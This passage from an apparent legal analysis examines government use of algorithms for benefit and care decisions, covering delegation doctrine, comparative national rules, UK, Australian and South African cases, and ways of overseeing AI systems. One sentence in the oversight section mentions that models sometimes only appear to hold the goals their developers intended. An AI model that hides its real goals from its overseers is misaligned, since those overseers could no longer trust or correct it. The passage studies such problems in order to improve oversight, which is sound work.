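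Coglianese and Lehr see an important difference between a model and the coal producers. The producers had their own interests, whereas officials specify an algorithm's goals. But the contractor that builds the algorithm also has interests. If the agency paid the firm 5 per cent of the debts recovered, every £1 million that the model waived would cost the firm £50,000. The argument therefore depends on officials choosing the goals and the cut-off, and being able to check what the firm delivers. *Consumers' Research* suggests that courts might accept fairly light supervision. In that case, however, the FCC had to consider one rate each quarter, while the hardship model would produce thousands of decisions.

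The Constitution also allows only properly appointed officers to hold positions that carry significant federal authority. In *Lucia* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers. Commission staff had chosen them, which was not a valid appointment, so Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before a different judge. In *Arthrex* (2021), the Court found a violation because patent judges could issue final rulings that no superior in the executive branch could review. It remedied this by letting the director of the Patent Office, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, review the rulings.

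These cases are better read as leaving the authority with an officer, who must be able to reverse the software's result. An agency might argue that they are irrelevant to software because nobody can appoint a model to an office, but it would be strange if the agency could cure an invalid appointment by replacing the judge with a program. Under *Arthrex*, the director must have the power to review decisions but need not review every case. The contractor's engineers aren't officers either, so if the agency could not change a result without the firm's cooperation, the officer would have only a formal power of review.

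The Court's latest decision on officials puts even more weight on personal accountability. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held by six votes to three that Congress may not restrict the President to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that only if the President can remove such subordinates "can they remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. An agency can switch off a model faster than a President can dismiss a commissioner, but the model has no job to lose, and the President cannot dismiss the contractor's engineers.

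### Thermometers and hardship

Coglianese and Lehr's boldest argument is that a machine-learning system is legally just a measuring instrument. When officials use a thermometer to work out how cold fish should be kept, nobody thinks they have delegated power to the thermometer. Coglianese and Lehr also rely on *Prometheus Radio* (2004), a case about FCC limits on how many radio stations one company could own in a local market. The FCC measured each market's concentration using audience figures from a private firm, Arbitron. A federal appeals court found no improper delegation, because the FCC remained the sole judge of whether a merger of stations served the public interest. Coglianese adds that an official who fines a food company need only show that a thermometer is accurate, not explain how it works. By analogy, an agency could justify a model's results by showing that it had validated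 the model.

The comparison with a thermometer works for some of what Joan's agency does. Software that adds up her payroll receipts is measuring something, and an official can compare its total with her payslips. But a thermometer only measures temperature, and somebody else has to decide how cold fish must be kept. The English case *Skinner* (1968) concerned a similar instrument, a breathalyser. An official had approved the device on the minister's behalf, and it was used to test drivers against an alcohol limit that Parliament had set.

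Unlike these instruments, the hardship model cannot be checked against an independent standard. Officials can check one thermometer against another because the temperature of the fish does not depend on anyone's opinion. Hardship, like the right length of a prison sentence, is a matter of judgment, so tests can show only whether the model agrees with past caseworkers.

The other difference is the cut-off. Suppose 900 of the 10,000 carers score 70 or more, and 1,600 score 60 or more. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 would waive another 700 debts, including Joan's. Testing cannot show which cut-off is right, because that depends on how the agency weighs a carer's hardship against the cost to taxpayers. If the contractor chose 70 because it was the default setting, the default determined government policy on which debts to waive.

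Coglianese and Lehr would reply that people must make such choices. They say that officials must specify the goals and the possible outcomes, and can always reject a result or "pull the plug". They also suggest that courts might look more closely at a system if only junior staff had chosen its objectives. These conditions make their argument much stronger, but it depends mostly on them. Coglianese and Lehr show that an agency can use a model without giving up its power, provided that someone with authority has defined hardship and set the cut-off, but calling the model a measuring instrument does not show that anyone has done so.

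The analogy to a thermometer is weakest when the system chooses between policies. Coglianese and Lehr imagine software that picks the best of several possible rules and issues it immediately, and they would treat this too as measurement. If one rule saved more money and another spared more people hardship, picking the best would mean deciding how much hardship a given saving was worth, a judgment that measuring temperature never requires.

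### Agencies that cannot explain their own systems

In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) think Coglianese and Lehr apply the tests for delegation but forget the reasons behind them. They doubt that an objective function at all resembles an intelligible principle, but their main objection is about legitimacy. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the usual defence of letting agencies share in it is that the modern world is too complicated for a few hundred legislators to manage, while agencies can build expertise and adapt to changing conditions. If officials pass their decisions to systems they don't understand and can't adjust, that defence no longer applies, and Congress could just as well buy the software itself.

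Their leading example comes from Arkansas. In 2016 the state stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm cut one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and said they had missed the errors that the claimants' lawyers found. The system's designers and suppliers could not or would not explain it either.

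Calo and Citron regard delegating legal power to software as different from ordinary outsourcing. A human contractor may be hard to supervise but can still have expertise, give reasons and respond to an unusual case. The systems they studied could do almost none of this. A nurse, for example, would have understood at once why an amputee was recorded as having no foot problems.

The evidence is selective, as Calo and Citron acknowledge. They drew on systems that people had challenged in court, which are likely to be among the worst, and most belonged to state governments. They also accept that officials could learn how their systems work and design them to allow for discretion, though two decades of experience made them sceptical. Expertise can also be built into software. Coglianese mentions a model that the US Veterans Administration adopted because it identified patients at risk of suicide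 better than psychiatrists did. Newer systems can respond to unusual facts and give reasons in plain language, so the complaint that software is inflexible is weaker than it was in 2021.

The objection still holds when officials have no grasp of what they have bought. A model might be more expert than anyone at the agency, but somebody there still has to know what it is for, where it fails and when to stop using it. The officials in Arkansas did not know these things. In Joan's case, the agency needs to know whether the model treats money saved for a wheelchair ramp as spare cash.

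### Controlling software as legislatures control agencies

The recent paper *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* offers a preliminary sketch of how to control AI, based on legislatures' long experience with expert agencies. It is about using AI systems to help govern AI, for instance by setting the level of risk that triggers a full safety evaluation, but its lessons apply more widely. It argues that mandates should be specific and limited, and that some decisions should stay with people. Where overseers can't judge whether an answer is correct, they can still require reasons, a full record of the evidence and a fixed procedure. American courts require these of agencies, and insist on an agency's true reasons instead of ones it thought of afterwards. The paper also suggests that the public should be able to comment, and that an accountable human may need to approve the most important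 results.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that government agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they rely on. The dossier would record the system's purpose, how well it performs for different groups, how it has changed, who is responsible for it and what the contractor refuses to disclose. If the agency had put the system through a proper independent audit, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable, but people could still win a challenge by pointing to specific flaws. Caputo thinks that a system so secret that nobody can evaluate it should not make decisions about people's rights.

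Caputo also wants significant updates to trigger public notice and an explanation. Suppose the contractor retrains the hardship model one weekend and Joan's score rises from 64 to 72, though nothing in her life has changed. The agency's policy on hardship has become more generous without anyone at the agency deciding to change it. Caputo would treat such a change as an amendment to the rule. This improves on the older doctrines, which judges designed for delegates who don't change so quickly.

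In some respects software should be easier to control than an agency. It is easier to test and correct, and Caputo argues that developers can train AI systems directly towards a statute's goals, whereas officials also care about their careers and politics. Researchers may also learn to inspect a model's reasoning in ways they can't inspect a person's. Caputo concedes that these methods are immature, and that models sometimes only appear to have the goals their developers intended.

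An agency may find it hard to take back power it has delegated to a model. It can switch the model off, just as Congress can take a power back from an agency, but if it has let its caseworkers go, nobody will be left to handle the next 10,000 hardship requests. It may also depend on a contractor who has made switching to another system expensive. Caputo recommends contracts that guarantee audits and let agencies change suppliers. An agency would also need to keep enough trained staff to manage without the model for a while.

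The analogy has a more basic flaw, because an agency has staff whom a committee can question, a superior can dismiss and a claimant can sometimes sue. When Michigan's unemployment software wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, claimants sued officials personally, along with a company that had helped build the system. Some caseworkers may also apply a harsh rule more gently, whereas a model applies the same mistake to everyone until someone outside it intervenes.

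A duty to give reasons, one of the borrowed controls, is also weaker when a model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its result. Caputo suggests testing each explanation against the evidence on file and the model's behaviour in similar cases.

Mandates for software should therefore be narrower than mandates for agencies. Congress can tell a commission to act in the public interest because the commissioners have reputations and jobs to lose and can recognise a result Congress would never have wanted. "Waive the debt if recovery would cause hardship" may be enough guidance for an experienced caseworker. Before a model applies that rule, an authorised official should settle what counts as hardship, how to count savings for a disabled relative's needs, and which cases must go to a person.

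## Rule-bound and discretionary decisions

An official who defines hardship in advance turns much of a judgment into a rule. Many governments prefer a simpler compromise, in which software decides where the law fixes the answer and a person makes any decision that involves discretion. For example, software would calculate Joan's average earnings and her debt, and an official would decide whether to waive the debt.

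One compromise is to let AI systems make rule-bound decisions and leave discretionary ones to people. If a statute allows only one correct figure, an official who confirms it adds little, and a tribunal can check it by repeating the calculation. But the compromise works only if people can tell the two kinds of decision apart, and legal systems disagree about how to do that and whether to attempt it at all.

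### Where five countries draw the line

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, comes closest to the pure compromise. An authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is a choice between legal consequences, such as whether to waive a debt. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether the facts meet a rule's conditions, as when examiners mark a state exam. Courts review such judgments only lightly.

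The second term applies only where the courts would defer to the authority's view. German courts normally decide for themselves what a vague word like "unreasonable" means and whether the facts satisfy it, so the authority has no legal latitude, however much thought the word demands. In such cases, section 35a does not stop software from applying vague words, provided that a legal provision permits the automation.

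Section 31a of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code sets a different rule for social benefits. It allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it does not mention discretion. Both laws require the authority to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. If Joan lived in Germany and wrote in about her back pay, she could rely on that duty, and a £1,300 lump sum might be enough reason for an official to handle her case.

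In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public bodies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Senators had objected that self-learning systems would end up setting the rules they applied. The Council upheld the law because it let software assess a person's situation only under rules and criteria that the responsible body had defined in advance. That body must also keep enough control of the system, as it changes, to explain to each person in detail how the system handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

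Under the ruling, the body must also disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, how the algorithm broadly works. It may not rely on the algorithm alone if those workings are a protected secret or if it is processing sensitive data such as health records. When someone asks for a decision to be reconsidered, the body may not simply rely on the algorithm again.

These rules still allow French agencies to use software for some discretionary decisions. A hardship model with a fixed cut-off might comply if the agency had defined its criteria and could explain Joan's score of 64. The same model would break the rules if it retrained itself over a weekend or used her brother's medical records.

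Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, changed its position on automated decisions within a year. Its 2019 rulings concerned software that allocated school posts and sent some teachers to distant provinces, while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In judgment 2270, issued in April, the court welcomed automation for standardised procedures that involve no discretion and use data that are certain and verifiable. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written by people, which judges must be able to scrutinise in full. In its view, people should exercise any discretion when they design the software.

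By December, in judgment 8472, the court saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. It even doubted the distinction between rule-bound and discretionary decisions, because every exercise of public authority involves some checking of facts against the law's purposes. Instead of relying on that distinction, the court required that people be able to know and understand the algorithm, that the algorithm not discriminate, and that a human be able to check, confirm or refute the result.

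Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board revised in 2025, bases the required human involvement mainly on a system's likely impact. It covers software, AI or not, that assists or replaces officials. A department must first complete a questionnaire, which places the system on one of four levels according to how serious, lasting and reversible its effects are likely to be. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The questionnaire asks about judgment and discretion, but the answer only contributes to the score. A Canadian agency might therefore be allowed to automate all of Joan's £130 case, including the waiver, but not a decision to end a disabled person's care, even if a fixed formula dictated the result.

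In Australia, a private member's bill that Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026 would limit automation based on both discretion and impact. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliament-tracking site, lists the bill as before parliament with no votes recorded. According to the site's machine-written summary, the bill prevents agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with specified exceptions, and requires a human override for high-risk systems. It would not itself authorise any automation. Agencies would have to assess the risks beforehand, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could audit their systems.

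Many of Chaney's constituents would reject the compromise. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the policy paper behind the bill, Chaney (2026) reports a survey of 761 people in the electorate of Curtin. Nearly 85 per cent wanted human oversight of every automated government decision, and the rest would have exempted only simple decisions with clear rules. People who answer an MP's survey are hardly a representative sample, but the result suggests that lawyers are more reassured than other people by the argument that "the law fixes the answer".

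### Judgment inside the rules

The law may determine the answer less precisely than it seems to. Joan's statute refers to "average weekly earnings" but does not say what period to average them over. Suppose that, leaving out the back pay, she earned £80 a week for 13 weeks and then £140 a week for the next 13. Her average over the 26 weeks is £110, so she owes £130. If the programmer instead averages each 13-week quarter separately, she was entitled to the full £80 a week in the first quarter and £60 a week in the second, so she owes £260.

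Either reading is defensible. Whoever picks the averaging period decides how much thousands of carers with irregular shifts will owe, and may not realise they are making a choice. Britain's real regulations on benefit earnings leave this choice open on purpose. For people with no regular cycle of work, officials may average over five weeks or over any other period that gives a more accurate figure. A caseworker can fit the period to the person, but a program needs either one period for everybody or a further rule for choosing between periods.

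Words such as "reasonable" are harder still. Suppose the statute let Joan deduct the reasonable cost of paying someone to sit with her brother while she worked. A programmer cannot code "reasonable" directly but can code "up to £12 an hour". Most claims would fit under that cap, and carers would know how much they could deduct. But a carer whose brother needs a nurse at £25 an hour could deduct only £12 of it, even though the whole expense is reasonable. The software exercises no discretion only because somebody has replaced the statutory word with a number. If caseworkers had adopted £12 as a policy, the rule against fettering would have obliged them to consider her case for deducting more.

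Even a speed limit leaves room for interpretation. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (Shay, Hartzog and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits against the same car, using recorded speeds from an hour-long commute. The programmers had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, yet some of their programs issued no tickets while others issued one for every reading above the limit. They had to decide how far over the limit was too far, and whether ten seconds of speeding was one offence or ten, because the law they were coding did not settle either question. The programmers had no legal training, and lawyers might have agreed more often, but they would have had to make the same choices.

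Programmers can also change the law by mistake when they translate it into code. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron reported that programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. Some of these rules caused the system to refuse health coverage on grounds that were not in the law.

Software can also keep applying a law after it has changed. In 2022 Australia's parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a jobseeker's payments. For over two years, the system went on stopping payments without an official making that decision, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The department responsible for employment had developed the new law itself, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* points out, but had not updated its own processes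 to follow it.

Agencies made policy in this way long before computers. The officials who wrote Britain's faulty guidance on carers' earnings were interpreting the law, just as a programmer does. But a guidance manual is written in ordinary language, so a welfare adviser can read it and a caseworker can notice when it makes no sense for a particular person. The Italian court's April 2019 approach is a sensible response. If code is a rule, an official with authority to make that rule should approve it, and the people it affects should be able to read and challenge it.

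### Paydays in Universal Credit

Sometimes a programmer translates a rule faithfully, but the rule itself is flawed. In *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), for example, four working single mothers brought a claim over Universal Credit because a shifted payday could put two salaries into one assessment period.

A low payment one month and a high one the next did not balance out. Claimants with children could earn a certain amount each month, the work allowance, before their benefit fell. After that they lost 63p for each extra pound. For example, a mother might earn £1,000 a month and have an allowance of £200, a figure chosen to keep the sums simple. In two ordinary months, she loses 63 per cent of £800 twice, or £1,008. If she is paid both salaries in the same month, she loses 63 per cent of £1,800, or £1,134, and nothing in the month without wages. She is £126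 worse off because she could not use the second month's allowance. Her income also swings by over £1,000 from one month to the next, which makes it hard to pay the rent.

The High Court had tried to solve the problem by reading the regulation flexibly. The Court of Appeal held that the wording did not allow this, since earnings counted in the period when the claimant received them. Officials had no discretion, so a caseworker calculating by hand would have had to reach the same result as the software, which applied the law correctly.

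The judges looked instead at the choice of rule. They accepted that calculating awards automatically from payroll data was a legitimate aim. But the problem was predictable, affected tens of thousands of people and was unrelated to the benefit's aims. Lady Justice Rose concluded that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix it. The government amended the regulations in November 2020 to let officials move a salary payment into a different assessment period.

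*Johnson* does not give courts a general power to rewrite rules that suit computers. A year later, in *Pantellerisco* (2021), the same court considered the case of a woman who worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage but was paid every four weeks. In most months her recorded earnings fell just short of the level needed to exempt her from a cap on benefits. She lost because the judges thought the government could reasonably keep a simple monthly rule here, since any remedy would have involved wider choices about how the benefit worked.

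A person harmed by a badly designed rule therefore has some protection, but the threshold is high. The protection also depends on who made the rule, because British courts can quash ministers' regulations for being irrational but cannot set aside an Act of Parliament on that ground. If the monthly formula had been in the Act itself, the four mothers would have needed a different argument.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

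Since 1 November 2025, software has determined how much home care the Australian government will fund for an older person. A trained assessor asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, in person or by telephone, as Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The assessor enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and an algorithm assigns a funding classification, which affects how much care the person gets. The eight ongoing classifications range from about A$11,000 to about A$78,000 a year. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category for Support at Home, the programme that pays for care in people's own homes, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The priority category affects how long the person waits for care.

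The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool's classification algorithm as rules-based. Because the tool is not a learned model, federal policy on the responsible use of AI does not cover it, as Chaney notes, even though the tool matters more to most older Australians than any government chatbot.

Fixed rules do not guarantee a correct result, because the result depends on the answers entered. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* explains that the tool combines 11 separately validated measures, and that their error rates compound. If each measure were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people. Many of those errors would be too small to change anyone's classification, and the true rates are unlikely to be so uniform. Still, testing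 each measure separately does not show how well they work together.

#### Removing the override

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing promised assessors an override in early guidance but removed it before the tool went live. A Senate hearing revealed that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates about the removal. Liao reports that assessors can change the system's inputs but not its classification. A conscientious assessor who thinks the result is far too low is therefore in an awkward position, because she can adjust only her description of the person.

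Complaints followed quickly. Some people asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse, and the tool put them on a lower level of support, iTnews reports. The tool also repeatedly underrated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help. The disease can progress within months, so a priority category based on how someone is managing today may be out of date before the care arrives. In June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. By then independent MP Monique Ryan had asked aged care minister Sam Rae in parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

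The department received 989 requests to review decisions made with the tool, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. (A Senate inquiry heard a different count, 834.) By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. These figures, from Liao, don't account for the other 65 finalised requests.

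Of the 224 reviews that either confirmed or changed a decision, 59 per cent changed it. People with strong grounds are more likely to ask for a review, so this figure cannot be taken as the tool's overall error rate. The minister expects about half a million assessments this year, which means roughly one person in 300 is asking for a review. That low rate does not show that the tool is usually right, because many others may be too ill to ask or may have heard that nobody can change the result.

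The 132 successes may not be evidence that the algorithm made mistakes. According to Chaney, whose paper relies on published reports, a reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the new information into the same tool. If so, reviews can correct a bad assessment but not a bad formula, because someone whose answers were all accurate would get the same result again, even if it was absurd.

#### The case for consistency

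The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited aged care money consistently and equitably. This is a serious argument, because two assessors can disagree about how much help the same frail widower needs, and he should not get less because he happened to meet the stricter one. An override would also favour families who argue well. And if assessors used it to raise the funding of one person in 20 by A$10,000 a year, the government would need another A$50 million a year for every 100,000 people, or would have to keep others waiting longer.

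Rae has also claimed that the new system is fairer, faster and more accurate than the one it replaced. The evidence for "faster" is the strongest of the three, but weaker than it sounds. In an interview reported in The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), Rae said that the median wait for an assessment had fallen to under a month, from as long as 10 months. That compares a typical wait now with one of the longest waits before. ANAO put the average wait at 53.5 days in October 2025, the month before the tool became mandatory. The algorithm also runs only after an assessor has seen the person, so it can do little to shorten the wait for an assessment.

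Consistency is valuable only if the rule is a good one, since a tool could consistently give everyone with motor neurone disease too low a priority. Letting assessors override the tool would make decisions less uniform, but the department would also learn where its formula fails, particularly if assessors had to record their reasons and the department had to read them.

Rae also answered that there had "always been human oversight", because a person carries out every assessment. A human does consider each case, unlike when software cut Joan's allowance overnight. But the assessor only supplies information, and the software decides. Laws that apply to decisions made without human involvement could easily fail to cover this arrangement, in which a professional spends an hour with someone and then has no say in the outcome.

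#### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed several features of the programme that were often accelerating older people's decline, including flaws in the assessment tool, long waits and higher prices.

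The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had introduced it without a meaningful risk assessment. Assessors had no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions, even ones they judged clinically inappropriate. The department had also not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt royal commission, one about explaining automated decisions and publishing the rules behind them, and the other about having a body audit them.

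The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", a phrase lawyers usually use for machine-learning models. Department staff could presumably read this tool's rules, but the public could not. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, 20 days before the report, and it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce a result.

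How well the department tested the tool is disputed. A Senate hearing was told that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the classification algorithm. Both accounts could be true, since testing the questions on people is different from testing the formula that turns their answers into funding. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman replied that the department had run those trials on previous versions of the tool and under older law.

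The Ombudsman did not check the algorithm's results for clinical accuracy or measure how often they were wrong. So there is good evidence that the department gave people too little protection against errors, but much less evidence about how many there were. Reports that the Ombudsman found "unfair outcomes" are consistent with this, because an investigator can find individual injustices without knowing how common they are. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027 and may provide the missing figures.

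#### Override or escalation

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials with delegated authority over assessments substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Senators from several parties had already passed a bill with a similar aim, introduced by the opposition's Anne Ruston. It would require the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgment. Decision notices would have to explain how the agency had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the algorithm had got it wrong could have a new assessment. The lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it in July 2026.

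The government chose something narrower. From 11 January 2027, an assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions, who will then get what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach" if a department official agrees. Rae described escalation and override as "importantly different". By The Weekly Times' count, the government had accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations. Rae said the department had accepted the others "at least in principle", though in its formal response it only noted the one about an override.

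The difference will matter most to people with common medical conditions but unusual circumstances. A man with a rare neurological disease is a clear candidate for escalation because the tool was not designed for him. An 84-year-old woman with arthritis and poor sight is the sort of person it was designed for, but if her husband, who did all the cooking and lifting, died last week, an assessor might see at once that her classification is too low. The Ombudsman's proposal would let an official correct it, whereas under the new pathway the assessor would have to argue that her conditions are too complex for the tool. Kate Chaney MP describes the government's change as limited to "clearly incorrect" cases. The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the change as sensible but wanted clearer rights of appeal and some allowance for circumstances that change after the assessment.

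### When the law leaves no discretion

The aged-care tool exposes a weakness in the compromise. An assessor's view of how much help an 84-year-old widow needs is plainly a matter of judgment, and the department once planned to let that judgment prevail. The law now gives assessors no power to depart from the result, so legally there is no discretion for software to take over. The five countries' tests would treat the tool very differently, assuming that they counted its classifications as fully automated:

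| Test | Main conditions | Would the aged-care tool pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Legal permission and no discretion | Probably, if the law expressly permitted it |
| Germany, social benefits | No reason for an official to handle the case | Doubtful where the assessor disagrees |
| France, 2018 | Rules fixed in advance, no sensitive data, reconsideration that does not rely on the algorithm alone | No, because it uses health data |
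| Italy, December 2019 | An algorithm people can understand and a human able to refute it | No |
| Canada | Low or moderate impact | Probably not |
| Australia's 2026 bill | No discretionary judgment, and an override if the risk is high | Not without an override |

Tests based only on discretion are the easiest to satisfy, because whoever writes the rules can remove the discretion first. Here, much of the detail is in the Aged Care Rules 2025, which the minister makes under an Act of Parliament, so the part of government that wants to automate can write the rule that makes automation acceptable. The French ban on self-revising algorithms would not rule out the tool either, because its formula changes only when someone changes it.

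Governments may sometimes replace officials' discretion with a fixed rule. Such a rule can be fairer than the judgment of a kind official, particularly to people who are bad at asking for help. Most countries, for example, pay a state pension from a fixed age. A man of 66 whose health is failing may need the money more than a healthy man of 67, but few people want officials to judge how old each applicant seems. Parliament debated the age, and everyone can read the rule and see how it applies to them.

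The aged-care formula has fewer of these advantages. For its first 11 months, people could not see how it worked, and it is meant to capture something far harder to measure than a date of birth. So a test for automation should also cover the earlier step of replacing discretion with a rule. A government that abolishes a discretion in order to automate should have to publish the new rule, show that it suits the people it will apply to, and explain what happens to those it does not suit.

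Germany's long-term care insurance shows that even a points system can leave room for judgment. The statute sets out how assessors' scores determine which of five care grades a person receives, so anyone can check the calculation. People with exceptional needs whose points fall short can still receive the highest grade on the professional judgment of care specialists. Very few people qualify for this exception, so it reduces consistency only slightly.

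## Notice, reasons and the ability to contest a decision

A German applicant who disagrees with her care grade can at least check the points it is based on. To get her notice corrected, Joan has to learn that the agency has made a decision, find out why, answer the case against her, and reach someone who can change the result. She can fail at any of these steps, even if the law gives her a right of appeal.

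### Where a challenge can fail

If the agency posts the notice to an old address, Joan's first sign of trouble is a smaller payment on Monday, and the time limit for an appeal may already be running. In *Anufrijeva* (2003), an asylum seeker's benefits stopped months before anyone told her that the Home Office had refused her claim. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that such a decision has no legal effect until the authorities communicate it. That rule only helps people who eventually hear about the decision and find a lawyer. Citron cites a report that courts in Los Angeles County made over 70 per cent of paternity findings in child support cases by default, and that more than a fifth of those defaults involved innocent people. Too many notices can be as bad as none, as when one Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its health coverage in six months.

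Suppose the notice does arrive, but it gives only Joan's average earnings and her debt. Unless it lists the back pay, she may assume she has misremembered her shifts. Even if she works out what happened, the online form may let her report a change of hours or the end of her caring role but have no box for back pay. The staff who answer the telephone may have no power to change the result.

A carer has to get through all four steps, so small failures at each one add up. If 70 per cent of those who reached each step got past it, only 480 of the 2,000 carers who are each asked for £650 too much would get a correction. If the agency wrote letters so clear that everybody understood the reasons, the number would rise to 686. Better explanations are worth having, but most of the carers would still be stopped at one of the other three steps.

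### An appeal without new evidence

In South Africa, the failure came at the third step. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 who cannot support themselves. Software checks each applicant against government databases and checks with banks how much money has gone into the applicant's account. If more than R624 arrives in a month, the system rejects the application, whatever the money was for. For example, it rejects an applicant whose sister sends R700 to buy school uniforms for her own children.

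Applicants could appeal, but the regulations barred them from submitting information they had not given when they applied, and the online form did not let them upload it. The brother in this example could know exactly why he had lost and still be unable to mention the uniforms. The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable test of income available for a grant on this scale, and said that appeals would catch the mistakes. In court, the government conceded that the appeals were too narrow.

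In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, High Court judge Twala (2025) struck down both automated checks. He found that the databases were out of date and that the bank check ignored why money had arrived. He held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that the government must also accept applications at its offices. He also deleted the word "not" from the rule on new evidence, so that appeals could consider it.

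The scale of the harm is less certain than the flaws in the procedure. The challengers relied on a 2021 research estimate that old data had caused 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people to be wrongly rejected. Approvals also fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new regulations arrived in April 2022. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley blames that fall on the digital application process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so software cannot account for the whole fall. Gaffley reads the judgment as a call for caution and does not think it makes automated decisions inherently unlawful.

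The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. About eight million people currently receive the grant. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government was delaying its plans for a permanent basic income until the judgment.

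### Rules hidden inside decisions

The South African rule about bank deposits was at least in published regulations, so people could find and challenge it. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron argued that automation often hides the rule inside the decision, which defeats two sets of safeguards.

American law has long treated rules and individual decisions differently. In *Londoner* (1908), the Supreme Court held that Denver had to give a hearing to landowners who faced a special tax because of their particular circumstances. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it held that nobody had a right to a hearing about a citywide tax increase, because hearing everyone would be impracticable. Congress later required agencies to publish most proposed rules and invite comments, which partly made up for the missing hearings. A person could therefore expect a hearing about her own facts or a public process about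 the rule.

Citron illustrates how software upsets this arrangement with the example of a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then sleeps on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps. A caseworker enters her details, answers a question about whether she is a "beggar", and accepts the computer's finding that she is not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have excluded everyone who stays with relatives, which would be a new and unlawful rule. The "beggar" question, which had no basis in federal or state policy, may also have affected the result.

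If the mistake was factual, she was entitled to a proper hearing, and if it came from a new rule, the public should have had a chance to comment on that rule. Because nobody can tell which it was, she is likely to get neither protection. A hearing officer will look for a mistake about her and may trust the computer's rule, and the public cannot object to a rule that exists only in code.

Human agencies blur this line too, as Britain did with its faulty guidance on carers' earnings. Citron's argument is strongest where code departs from the published rule without anyone noticing. The argument needs some adjustment for learned models, which may contain no rule that an agency could publish for comment. The agency could instead invite comments on the model's purpose, data and cut-off.

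The Arkansas Supreme Court applied the rule-making half of this argument in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a case about the algorithm that had replaced nurses' home-care assessments. The state had published a notice about its new programme without mentioning the algorithm. The court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm, because the public had not had proper notice. The case was easier to win because the claimants did not have to show that the algorithm had treated any of them wrongly. However, the state could still adopt the same algorithm again if it consulted properly.

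### The price of looking inside

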